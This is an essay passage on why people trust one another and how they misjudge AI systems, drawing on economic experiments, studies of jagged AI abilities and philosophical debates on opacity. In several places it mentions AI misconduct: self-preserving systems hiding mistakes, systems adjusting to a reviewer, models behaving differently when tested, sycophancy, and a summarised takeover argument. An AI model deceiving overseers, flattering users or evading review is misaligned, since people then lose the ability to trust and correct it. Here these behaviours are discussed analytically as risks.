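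Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021), in *How to create trust quickly*, tested several possible sources of swift trust by asking 172 project managers about their most recent completed project. Managers reported more early trust in colleagues when roles had been clear and when they expected to work together again. Trust in colleagues' ability was more strongly related to clear roles than to expected future work (regression coefficients of 0.50 and 0.29), while the reverse was true of trust in their good will (0.24 for clear roles and 0.43 for expected future work). This fits Hardin's account, since a job title is little evidence of whether a colleague will look after your interests.

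Certificates and memberships of professional associations didn't predict trust. This fits poorly with Zucker's account, though employers may already have checked these credentials before choosing the team. The managers were also describing past projects, and if a project went well, they may have remembered the roles as clearer and the early trust as greater than they were.

Trusting a role can be dangerous when someone can fake it. On 22 July 2011, a gunman reached the Norwegian island of Utøya by wearing a police uniform, then began killing people at a youth camp. During the attack, a Norwegian couple rightly trusted four real police officers they had never met, taking them aboard their boat and racing them towards the island.

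### Cooperation with and without punishment

If people behave well because betrayal would have bad consequences for them, they should behave worse when it has none. Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested this in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* with 112 students in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including its contributor.

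Each student ended the round with 32 tokens if all four contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed. A student who gave nothing while the other three gave everything would end up with 44, so a selfish student would always give nothing.

In half the rounds, the students could then see what each anonymous group member had contributed and pay to punish any of them. The first punishment point cost one token and cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. If three full contributors each spent one token to punish the student with 44, that student would keep 30.8, slightly less than they would have earned by cooperating.

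| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group each round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as the researchers introduced punishment and fell as soon as they removed it. This is good evidence that the prospect of being punished keeps many people cooperative.

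However, the same experiment is hard to explain by self-interest alone. Punishing cost money, and a student in a constantly changing group had almost no chance of benefiting from it later. If everyone had been selfish, nobody would have punished anyone, and the threat would have been empty. Fehr and Gächter found that free riding made cooperators angry, and they argue that this anger makes the threat credible. The students who feared punishment were right to expect that others would get angry and pay to punish them.

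*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) notes that people in some societies punish those who cooperate as well as those who don't. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game, such as group size and whether players could chat, with 7,100 participants. In the first set of experiments, punishment raised average contributions only from 73% to 80% of what players had. It also lowered average group earnings, because both punishing and being punished cost money. Earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. The effect varied widely, and in some versions of the game punishment made groups much better off.

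Without punishment, these players contributed 73%, while the students Fehr and Gächter tested contributed 19% in changing groups and 38% in fixed ones. Punishment was clearly not the only way to get people to cooperate. But most of the games had several rounds, so players may also have been thinking about how others would treat them later.

### When the contract ends

Contracts also penalize betrayal, or even make it impossible. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a 2002 study in which Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied what happens to trust when a contract is removed. The first player in each pair could keep $8 or hand it over, in which case it became $24. The second player could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. The first player stood to gain or lose $4 by handing over the money, so by Coleman's rule doing so was worthwhile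 if the chance of an equal split was above one half.

Some first players heard that their partner had chosen a binding contract, and all of them handed over the money. After two rounds, they heard that the partner had rejected the contract, and only about 40% continued to trust. Among pairs who never had a contract, about 86% trusted at the start, and trust did not drop similarly in the third round.

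Part of the drop makes sense, because two good rounds under a binding contract are no better evidence of honesty than a strategic defector's clean record. But ignoring those rounds would only have returned trust to its starting level, which was 86% among players without contracts, so something else must have pushed the figure down to 40%. Malhotra and Murnighan thought players had credited the contract, rather than their partner, for the good behaviour. Players may also have reasonably wondered why their partner had suddenly rejected the contract.

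Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites several other studies in which enforcement weakened people's own motivation to cooperate. But WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* reports a study of real companies, by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, in which contracts and trust supported each other. The results may be compatible, because business contracts also set out who should do what, and no contract covers every way a firm can fall short. A partner who behaves well where the contract is silent still gives evidence of its character.

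A family that watches the babysitter on camera all evening has the same problem as the players with contracts. The family may keep the child safe, but it learns little about how the babysitter behaves when nobody is watching.

### When nobody can punish

Fear of punishment can't explain why people in Berg's anonymous trust game returned money they could have kept, or why people contribute at first in public goods games without punishment. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 such public goods experiments, in which players began by contributing an average of 40–60% of what they had, but by the last round 73% of players gave nothing.

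That decline can happen even if most of them aren't selfish. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found that many people want to contribute if others do, but slightly less than others. If everyone starts at 10 tokens and then gives 80% of what others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to 1.3 tokens by the tenth round, so a group of fairly cooperative people can end up looking almost entirely selfish.

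People may well be honest in the laboratory because they bring habits from a life in which cheating usually has consequences. Someone who thinks consequences explain trust could offer this explanation, but they would have to accept that something inside people now keeps them honest when the consequences are absent. The babysitter's employers would benefit from such a habit wherever it came from.

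Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from some countries, including Norway and Sweden, left no tickets unpaid, while those from a few others averaged more than a hundred unpaid tickets each a year. When the city gained the power to take away their special number plates, violations fell by about 98%. Penalties made a large difference overall, but some diplomats had behaved well without them.

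### Penalties need motives

A penalty deters the babysitter from stealing only if

d × L > G,

where d is the chance that she is caught, L is how much she would mind the penalty, and G is how much she would value what she took. The law can change d and the size of the fine. But L also depends on her. If she doesn't mind the penalty at all, L is zero, and even certain detection won't stop her.

The parents assume that L is large because nearly everyone wants money, freedom and other people's respect. They assume she shares these human motives for the same reason they expect her to pull her hand away from a hot stove. Hardin's account also depends on this assumption, since the parents must know what her interests are before they can believe that those interests include their own. Passengers feel safe because the pilot will share their fate, but this didn't protect Lubitz's passengers, because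 he wanted to die. For the same reason, the threat of dismissal, prison or disgrace couldn't deter him.

Penalties also restrain some people who lack ordinary sympathy. Suppose one babysitter in a hundred lacks the ordinary response to a crying child, but 95% of those would still look after the child properly to keep their jobs and stay out of trouble. The chance of hiring a babysitter whom neither sympathy nor self-interest restrains is then 1 in 2,000. That is low enough for parents who need to be 99.9% sure, although neither sympathy nor fear of penalties would have been enough alone.

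The usual reasons for thinking that a person has a lot to lose by being caught don't apply to an AI system. It didn't grow up learning to fear disgrace, and nobody can send it to prison. Its developers could threaten to shut it down or retrain it, but this would deter it only if it acts to avoid those outcomes. They would have to study the system to find out whether it does, because they can't assume it shares their own feelings about being shut down. If it does act to avoid them, it may also have a reason to hide its mistakes, just as a thief has a reason to hide a theft.

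A system that cannot be punished will not necessarily behave badly. People ride in lifts every day, although a lift cannot be punished. The threat of punishment matters only if a system would otherwise do something harmful, and the diplomats who paid their tickets show that even agents with selfish temptations can behave well without penalties. But without that threat, people have one less reason to trust the system, so their other reasons have to be stronger.

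People can also aim penalties at someone who does mind them. Schneier wants the law to hold the people and companies behind AI systems responsible, since they control how the systems are built. Hygiene fines protect a restaurant's customers in much the same way, by giving the owner a reason to keep the refrigerator working. But fines can only make a company try harder, and a larger fine won't help if its engineers don't know how to make a system reliable.

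Some safeguards don't depend on anyone's motives. A locked medicine cabinet keeps out a toddler who doesn't understand punishment. A bank can require a clerk to approve every payment an AI system proposes, and as long as the clerk catches the bad ones, the bank doesn't need to know the system's goals. But if the system can take the clerk's review into account, ten thousand good proposals are weak evidence of what it would do if the bank let it send money on its own.

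## What happens when people judge AI as they judge people

If a babysitter says she is a trainee nurse who has just passed a pharmacology exam, the parents will assume she can read the dose on a bottle of children's paracetamol. This is a good inference because people who have mastered the hard part of a subject can almost always do the easy part, so one success can reveal a lot about a person. People make the same kind of inference about AI systems, but abilities that go together in people may not go together in an AI system.

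*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes a pattern that confuses people who judge AI as they judge one another. An AI system may answer one question correctly, then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Researchers call such abilities jagged. A jagged system can be very accurate on average and still be hard to use, because its users can't tell which answers to rely on.

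### From one answer to the next

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt more tasks than any user could test, so people try a few questions and generalise from the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this with a "human generalization function", which represents how likely people think a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

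Two imaginary models illustrate the danger of judging AI as we judge people. Both get all arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is more capable. But someone who sees that the first is limited to arithmetic will use it only for arithmetic, and every answer will be right. Someone who sees the second solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all mathematics. If a third of their questions are about single-variable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong.

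To measure how people generalise, the researchers asked them how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in standard tests of language models. With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their mind, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change was more likely. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. Given one pair where people had changed their minds and one where they hadn't, it identified the first about 81% of the time, so people must generalise in fairly consistent ways. It also predicted that people would change their minds more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

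Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models, giving more weight to mistakes for users who had more to lose. For example, a user who would lose 99 times as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one needs to be 99% sure that the answer is right. For users who needed to be only 50% sure, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.57 out of 1, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the worst, 0.47. For users who needed to be 99% sure, Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, and GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379. The researchers concluded that when the stakes are high, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them.

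The second gap is tiny, and each score is based on only 500 pairs of questions. At the 99% setting, the score also depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, regardless of how many there are. The scores imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of success on questions the models failed. It is safer to conclude that people foresaw GPT-4's mistakes no better than those of Alpaca, a much weaker model, though they would have met fewer of GPT-4's. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models make different mistakes.

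### Why an easy mistake looks so bad

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) proposes that people generalise by assuming that everyone has some level of ability in a subject and every task some level of difficulty. Suppose half the students in a class are strong and half are weak. Strong students solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. A teacher who sees whether a student solves one problem can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely the student is to be strong.

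| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% |
| Solves a hard problem | 86% |
| Fails a hard problem | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 9% |

People judge a student harshly for failing an easy problem because strong students almost never do. This reasoning is sound for students, but it's unsound for an AI system if the problems that are easy for people aren't the ones that are easy for the system.

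In 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult, but it failed about as often on problems people found easy as on those they found hard. The researchers then paid 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on such problems, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would do.

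For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed a problem, participants' forecasts of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Accurate forecasts would have fallen by 10 points for a person and about zero for ChatGPT. So participants expected a problem's difficulty for people to matter less for ChatGPT, but they still overestimated how much it mattered. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

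Another experiment tested whether people correct this with experience. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system, and learned after each choice whether the answer was right. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would handle ten final problems of each kind. Giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI was the best choice and would average 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI.

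Dreyfuss and Raux showed 59 participants an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. For 58 others, they described the AI as a black box and removed every human touch. In the first group, 34% gave the AI both easy and hard problems, and 55% made the best choice. In the second, the figures were 15% and 73%. The researchers think the human touches made people reason as they would about a person, so that seeing the AI do better on hard problems convinced them it must be better at easy ones too. But the groups were small, and the human touches may simply have made people like the AI more.

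### A chatbot for parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested their idea on Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on brands of baby food, but it is a much more understandable mistake.

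The researchers found pairs of real answers like these, which parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They showed the reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expecting parents and the strange ones to 454 others. The strange mistakes lowered people's opinion of Dewey's performance 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to either Dewey or parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use it, or roughly 15 people and 6 people.

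If a babysitter answered a question about car seats by talking about baby food, the parents would wonder whether she was well. The chatbot Dewey can make that mistake and still be a good source of advice, and parents rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. But the participants had seen only its failures, so they couldn't know this. Judging Dewey by those failures would be a mistake only if strange errors are no more common in bad chatbots than in good ones, and a study of one chatbot can't show whether that is true.

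### When the kind of mistake made little difference

A more recent experiment produced a different result. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them $0.50 each time it drew the diagram they wanted. The researchers picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

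Average bids fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid $0.25, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.161).

One possible reason is that bids are an insensitive measure. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and had cared only about average winnings, they should have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. They may have doubted their own ability to write good descriptions, or disliked the risk. Raising the number of failures from one to five changed bids by only 6 cents, so the effect of difficulty would probably be small too, and a true difference of about three cents would still fit the data. When the researchers asked people whether AI improved their performance at work, failures on easy diagrams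 did lower their ratings significantly more than failures on hard ones. So difficulty may affect what people believe without much affecting what they will pay.

The two studies also gave people different amounts of information. In the experiment on beliefs about mathematics, participants saw ChatGPT attempt a single problem, so they could generalise only by making assumptions about how abilities go together. Anthis and colleagues showed ten attempts, with all the failures on the simpler diagrams, so people could see what the tool was bad at and didn't need to treat the failures as a sign of general incompetence. The researchers suggest that people may not mind a tool with an unusual pattern of failures as long as they can tell what the pattern is. People aren't confused, for example, by a calculator that is far better than they are at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. Clear patterns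 can't be the whole explanation, though, since some participants who chose between a person and an AI 60 times still gave the AI the wrong problems.

People may also have got used to AI systems that fail at easy things. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five failures on easy diagrams lowered bids significantly more than five on hard ones. People who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. The researchers had not predicted this pattern and found it while exploring their data, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

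### Too much trust or too little

Failures reduced people's bids in every version of that experiment. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues reported a stronger effect, which they called algorithm aversion. People who had seen an algorithm make even a small mistake often stopped using it, and they judged it more harshly than a human adviser who made mistakes. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, likewise concludes that trust in AI falls quickly after errors, especially on tasks that people consider easy.

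Other studies have found the opposite, that people trust machines more than they trust one another. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how well they and a partner had done. Without feedback, people thought another person had got 0.8 more questions right than they had themselves, and an AI system 3.0 more. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic, which is almost the reverse of a jagged system. Feedback lowered their estimates within a few rounds. But after 16 rounds, people with a highly accurate partner still rated an AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

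The two sets of results may be compatible. If people start by expecting a machine to be nearly perfect, its first mistake will surprise them more than a person's would. The task also matters, since people tend to expect more of AI on factual questions than on matters of judgement. What people say about AI can also differ from what they do. Everett and colleagues describe an unpublished study in several countries in which people said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but were swayed about equally by both.

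High expectations of AI were still common in 2026. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants predicted that help from AI would speed up 18 of 24 tasks, while help from another person would speed up only 5. On average, they expected the AI to save 68.5 seconds. It saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no measurable time on easy ones, perhaps because explaining an easy task to a chatbot takes as long as doing it.

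People also seem to simplify what they learn. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which users tended to see a language model as either able or unable to do something, with nothing in between. Even experts may generalise too freely. Some social scientists use language models to stand in for human participants, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model gives human-like answers in one study, researchers may expect it to do so in related ones, as a person would.

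### What would an AI choose?

These studies are all about whether an AI system can do a task. Trust also depends on what the system would choose when there is no single right answer, such as how much of someone's money to risk or give away. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people can predict such choices.

In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions with tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then predicted the average choices that an AI chatbot had made when told to decide for a busy human user. They saw the chatbot's instructions but weren't told that it was GPT-4o, and they earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the correct answer. In September, 300 other people made the same decisions and predicted one another's average choices.

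| Decision | First group's choice | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Second group's choice | Prediction for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 | 31 | 33 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 | 85 | 84 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 296 | 291 |
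| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 20 | 24 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 | 59 | 68 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled on the way | 29 | 33 | 64 | 21 | 25 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved on the way | 28 | 30 | 39 | 20 | 23 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 55% | 56% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 49 | 49 |

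In all nine decisions, people's average prediction of what GPT-4o would choose was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On a scale where 0 means the prediction matched the human average and 1 means it matched GPT-4o, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so people anticipated at most a fifth of the difference between GPT-4o's choices and their own.

GPT-4o also made an unusual combination of choices. It gave a stranger almost half of its 100 tokens, which would be generous for a person, but cooperated only 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who had seen only the gifts, and judged GPT-4o as they would judge a person, would probably have expected it to cooperate. The trainee nurse example shows the same problem with judging skill.

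People also projected their own choices onto GPT-4o. For every 10 extra tokens that participants gave away out of 100, they predicted on average that GPT-4o would give 3.5 more. In the second group, they predicted that other people would give 5.5 more. Across the nine decisions, projection onto GPT-4o was on average 87% as large as projection onto people, and in three decisions it was larger. The more generous participants also predicted a larger gift from 200 tokens, a decision they had never faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers.

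People have less reason to project their own choices onto GPT-4o than onto other people, though they do both to a similar degree. A person's own choice is a small sample of what people choose, as research on false consensus shows. It may also be some evidence of what GPT-4o would choose, since GPT-4o learned from human writing, but it should be weaker evidence.

The predictions about people were far more accurate than those about GPT-4o. For the gift from 300 tokens, the average prediction was off by 9 tokens for people and by 52 for GPT-4o. He and colleagues suggest that humans may be better at predicting other humans. But some of this accuracy requires no insight, because people who assume others would choose as they would themselves will still be right on average. If the same people assume this of GPT-4o, their average prediction is still the human average, so it is wrong by however much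 GPT-4o differs from people. The two groups also differed somewhat in age and took part eight months apart.

Experience with AI didn't seem to help. People who used it at least two days a week projected about as much as those who used it less, and their predictions were no more accurate. Regular users may rarely find out what a chatbot would choose for them in situations like these, so they have little chance to learn.

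Newer models might choose differently, especially since GPT-4o had to answer without first working through the problem. People's predictions were also closer to the choices of some smaller models than to GPT-4o's. The gap between the average person and an AI system could therefore shrink or disappear. Projection is harder to remove by improving the model, because if a generous person and a selfish one each expect the same AI system to choose as they would, at least one of them must be wrong.

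### How a better model can leave its user worse off

He et al. prove that people who misjudge an AI system may not benefit when it improves. Suppose a man gives money to a different charity every month. The right amount is £50 on average, but it varies with how effective the charity is, with a standard deviation of £10. Researching each charity would take more effort than it is worth to him, so he can either give £50 every time or let an AI system that knows about the charities choose the amount.

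As in their model, his loss is the square of the error in pounds. If he always gives £50, his average loss is 10², or 100. The AI system always gives too much. He expects it to choose roughly as he would, so he notices only half of the excess.

| AI system gives too much by | He thinks it is | Loss he expects from using it | What he does | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £22 | £11 | 121 | Gives £50 | 100 |
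| £18 | £9 | 81 | Uses the AI system | 324 |
| £8 | £4 | 16 | Uses the AI system | 64 |

When the developers reduce the excess from £22 to £18, the system becomes better aligned with what he wants, but his loss more than triples. The old version was bad enough to put him off, and the new one looks good enough to use even though it is still bad. Someone who judged both versions correctly would use neither and lose nothing from the change. Further improvement helps him once the excess falls below £10. But if he noticed only a fifth of the excess, the most that people anticipated in the experiment, he would wrongly use any system that gave between £10 and £50 too much.

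Projecting one's own tastes has a similar effect. Suppose the system gives exactly what the average donor would want, but this man wants to give £16 more to every charity. If he expects the system to share 40% of his extra generosity, he expects it to miss by £9.60, so he uses it and loses 256 instead of 100. A man who wanted to give £17 more would expect a miss of £10.20 and keep choosing for himself, so his more unusual tastes would leave him better off than the first man.

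The experiment shows that people misjudge GPT-4o in the way described in the model, but not that they lose money as a result, because the participants never delegated a decision to it. The model also leaves out learning. A donor who looked up a few of the charities afterwards would find that each gift was £18 too high, and he could subtract £18 from the next one. That works because this imaginary system always makes the same mistake. If its mistakes varied unpredictably, he would learn much less about the next gift from checking a few earlier ones.

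## What could justify trust in an opaque AI system

People who judge an AI system as they would judge a person often misjudge it, so they need another basis for trusting it. They could demand that developers show how the system works inside. People don't demand this of babysitters, pilots or judges, and philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to demand it of machines.

### The charge of a double standard

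*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A bank clerk who refuses a loan can give reasons, but may leave out, or not even know, that the applicant's unshaven face made a difference. Courts and banks accept such reasons from people anyway. Zerilli and colleagues think courts and banks should accept the same kind of explanation from a machine, such as which factors it considered and how much each one counted, without asking for its internal calculations.

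Demanding more transparency from AI systems than from people can do harm. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. If a hospital replaced a system that misses 2% of tumours with a simpler one that misses 4%, it would miss twice as many tumours in exchange for a kind of transparency that nobody expects of a radiologist.

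People may ask less of one another than of algorithms because they think they understand other people. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who concluded that people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions. The researchers attribute this partly to projection, since people assume that a judge or doctor decides much as they would, but are less likely to assume this of an algorithm.

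Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the higher demand in 2022. One of their examples is the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people after a faulty sensor gave the plane's automatic stability system false readings. Engineers who wanted to prevent another crash needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. An explanation that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would have left that out. Engineers could also change the design, whereas nobody can rewire a babysitter's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore hold the makers of a system more responsible for its decisions than people usually are for one another's.

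They add that some systems may have no humanlike reasons to give. An image-recognition system might identify dogs by combining pixel values into a quantity that people have no word for. The crash shows that someone must be able to examine a system's design, but not that every passenger must understand it before boarding.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that people may be just as opaque as machines, but argues that their hidden processes differ in what they can lead to. Human processes evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, while AI systems change quickly and developers build them from different data for different purposes. Hill says that if a new kind of human appeared who varied as much and changed as fast as AI systems do, we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them either.

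On this view, the same standard applies to people and AI systems, but people meet it more easily because we start with more reason to trust them. Hill goes too far in calling human opacity safe, as the Germanwings crash shows. But we know roughly how rarely pilots deliberately crash planes, and we have no comparable figure for a new AI system.

### Alien minds

Mark Bailey argues in Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* that AI lacks the qualities that would make it worthy of trust. He says trust requires us to predict what others will do and to expect them to act as they should. People can predict one another because they share human experience. Bailey calls AI systems "alien minds" that can't explain their decisions and don't adjust their behaviour to how others see them.

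Stephen Downes replied to Bailey's essay with a parody, *Why humans can't trust humans*, which repeats the essay almost word for word but replaces AI with humans. Much of it still makes sense. Nobody can read the trillions of connections in a human brain, people often make up reasons for their decisions afterwards, and raising children to behave as expected is hard.

Downes's parody fails when it reaches shared experience. He has to write that such experience makes some humans predictable to others but "doesn't extend to other humans", which is true of only a few people. His parody is therefore a good reply to the claim that opacity alone makes something untrustworthy, but a poor reply to the claim that people are alike and AI systems are unlike them.

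Two of Bailey's other claims now look doubtful, because chatbots readily explain their decisions, though the explanations may be wrong, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Bailey thought people were trustworthy partly because they respond to being observed, but when an AI system does so during a test, that is a reason for caution.

### Trusting results without following the steps

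Reliabilist philosophers think a belief can be justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if nobody can follow the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which take far more steps than any scientist could check. They point out that mathematicians face a similar problem when they prove something about every whole number without examining each one. A scientist can have four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

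- tests of whether the program does its calculations correctly and its results match the world;
- checks on whether the results survive changes in the model's assumptions;
- the successes and failures of earlier simulations;
- the knowledge of experts.

Durán has since extended this view to other algorithms. Developers of a chatbot can collect similar evidence, but it may be less useful for predicting how the chatbot will behave in unfamiliar situations, because nobody wrote down the rules by which a language model answers questions. A weather simulation is built around physical laws that scientists have tested in many other ways, so they have some reason to trust it in conditions where it has never been tried.

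Suppose a face-recognition program identifies thousands of suspects correctly, then places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. Its success rate barely changes, but the philosopher Paul Humphreys thought that one such error could be enough reason to stop treating the program as a source of knowledge.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that these errors happen when some check on the program was inadequate, incorrect or missing. One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4. But the new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software had set aside for it, and engineers had not properly checked that the software suited the new flight path.

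That reply is convincing for rockets, because engineers can prove in advance that a number will fit. Engineers have no comparable proof that a language model will never give dangerous advice, so they may discover that a check was missing only when the error occurs. Even a long clean record can't rule out rare disasters.

### What a trustworthy manner shows

If we are justified in trusting other people partly because they are like us, it matters how similar AI systems are to us. The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2026 that we should trust AI systems less than people, even when the systems behave in ways that would seem trustworthy in a person.

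One of Krueger's reasons is that AI systems process information differently from people. An attacker can change a picture in a way nobody notices and make an image-recognition system mislabel it completely. His other reason is that developers train AI systems to produce answers that people approve of. If people prefer answers that seem honest and caring, training will make the answers seem that way, whether or not it makes the system safe. Krueger points to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to win approval by flattering users or hiding unwelcome facts.

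Bayes' rule shows why a warm manner is less informative when training produces it in safe and unsafe AI systems alike. Suppose 90% of good babysitters and 60% of bad ones seem warm and open. A warm and open manner then multiplies the odds that a babysitter is good by 1.5. If training makes 99% of both safe and unsafe AI systems seem warm and open, that manner doesn't change the odds that a system is safe.

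People can barely tell liars from truth-tellers by their behaviour, which weakens Krueger's argument that human manner is more informative than an AI system's because most people get nervous when they lie. Parents also train children to seem polite and caring, and many of those children grow up to be polite and caring. Training on approval might likewise make an AI system safe as well as pleasant. But we can't tell from its pleasant manner whether that happened, so we need evidence that isn't a direct product of the training.

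### What models learn from human writing

In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave reasons to expect some likeness between AI systems and people. He argued that language models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, so human ideas, including ideas of good and bad, can shape their motives. He considered evolution a poor comparison because it shaped animals to pass on their genes without giving them any idea of what a gene was.

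Carlsmith was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. By his summary, they argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would take over the world and make it worthless to us. He finds the strange drives plausible but doesn't think disaster follows. A system with alien motives will behave oddly in some situations that weren't in its training. He compares this to an image-recognition system mistaking an altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus. The odd behaviour would lead to catastrophe only if it occurred in situations that matter and took the form of seizing power.

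Human motives wouldn't be enough to make such a system safe either, since few people would want to give any human unlimited power. Carlsmith would prefer that developers build systems that follow instructions safely and don't resist correction or shutdown. This makes it less important for a system to have exactly the right values. But a user deciding whether to trust the system still needs some reason to believe that its odd behavior won't occur in dangerous situations.

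Carlsmith also asks people to be consistent about evidence. Many became more worried in 2023 when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, behaved strangely with users. He says they should also become less worried when chatbots behave well. He is right, but the two changes needn't be the same size. A threat from a babysitter should change the parents' minds more than one pleasant evening, and a chatbot's pleasant behaviour is weaker evidence because developers train for it.

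Researchers can measure likeness one trait at a time. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, studied how much 20 language models expected second players in the trust game to return. They showed a model how much five players had returned and asked what fraction another player would return. They used the answer to generate five new results, showed those to the model, and repeated this for 30 rounds. Each round passes on only a little information, so the starting figures lose their influence and the answers come to reflect the model's own expectations.

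GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to how people behaved in the trust games Johnson and Mislin collected, where second players returned an average of 37% of what they received. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. This is evidence that GPT-4.1 has learned roughly what people do, but a model can predict people well without behaving like them.

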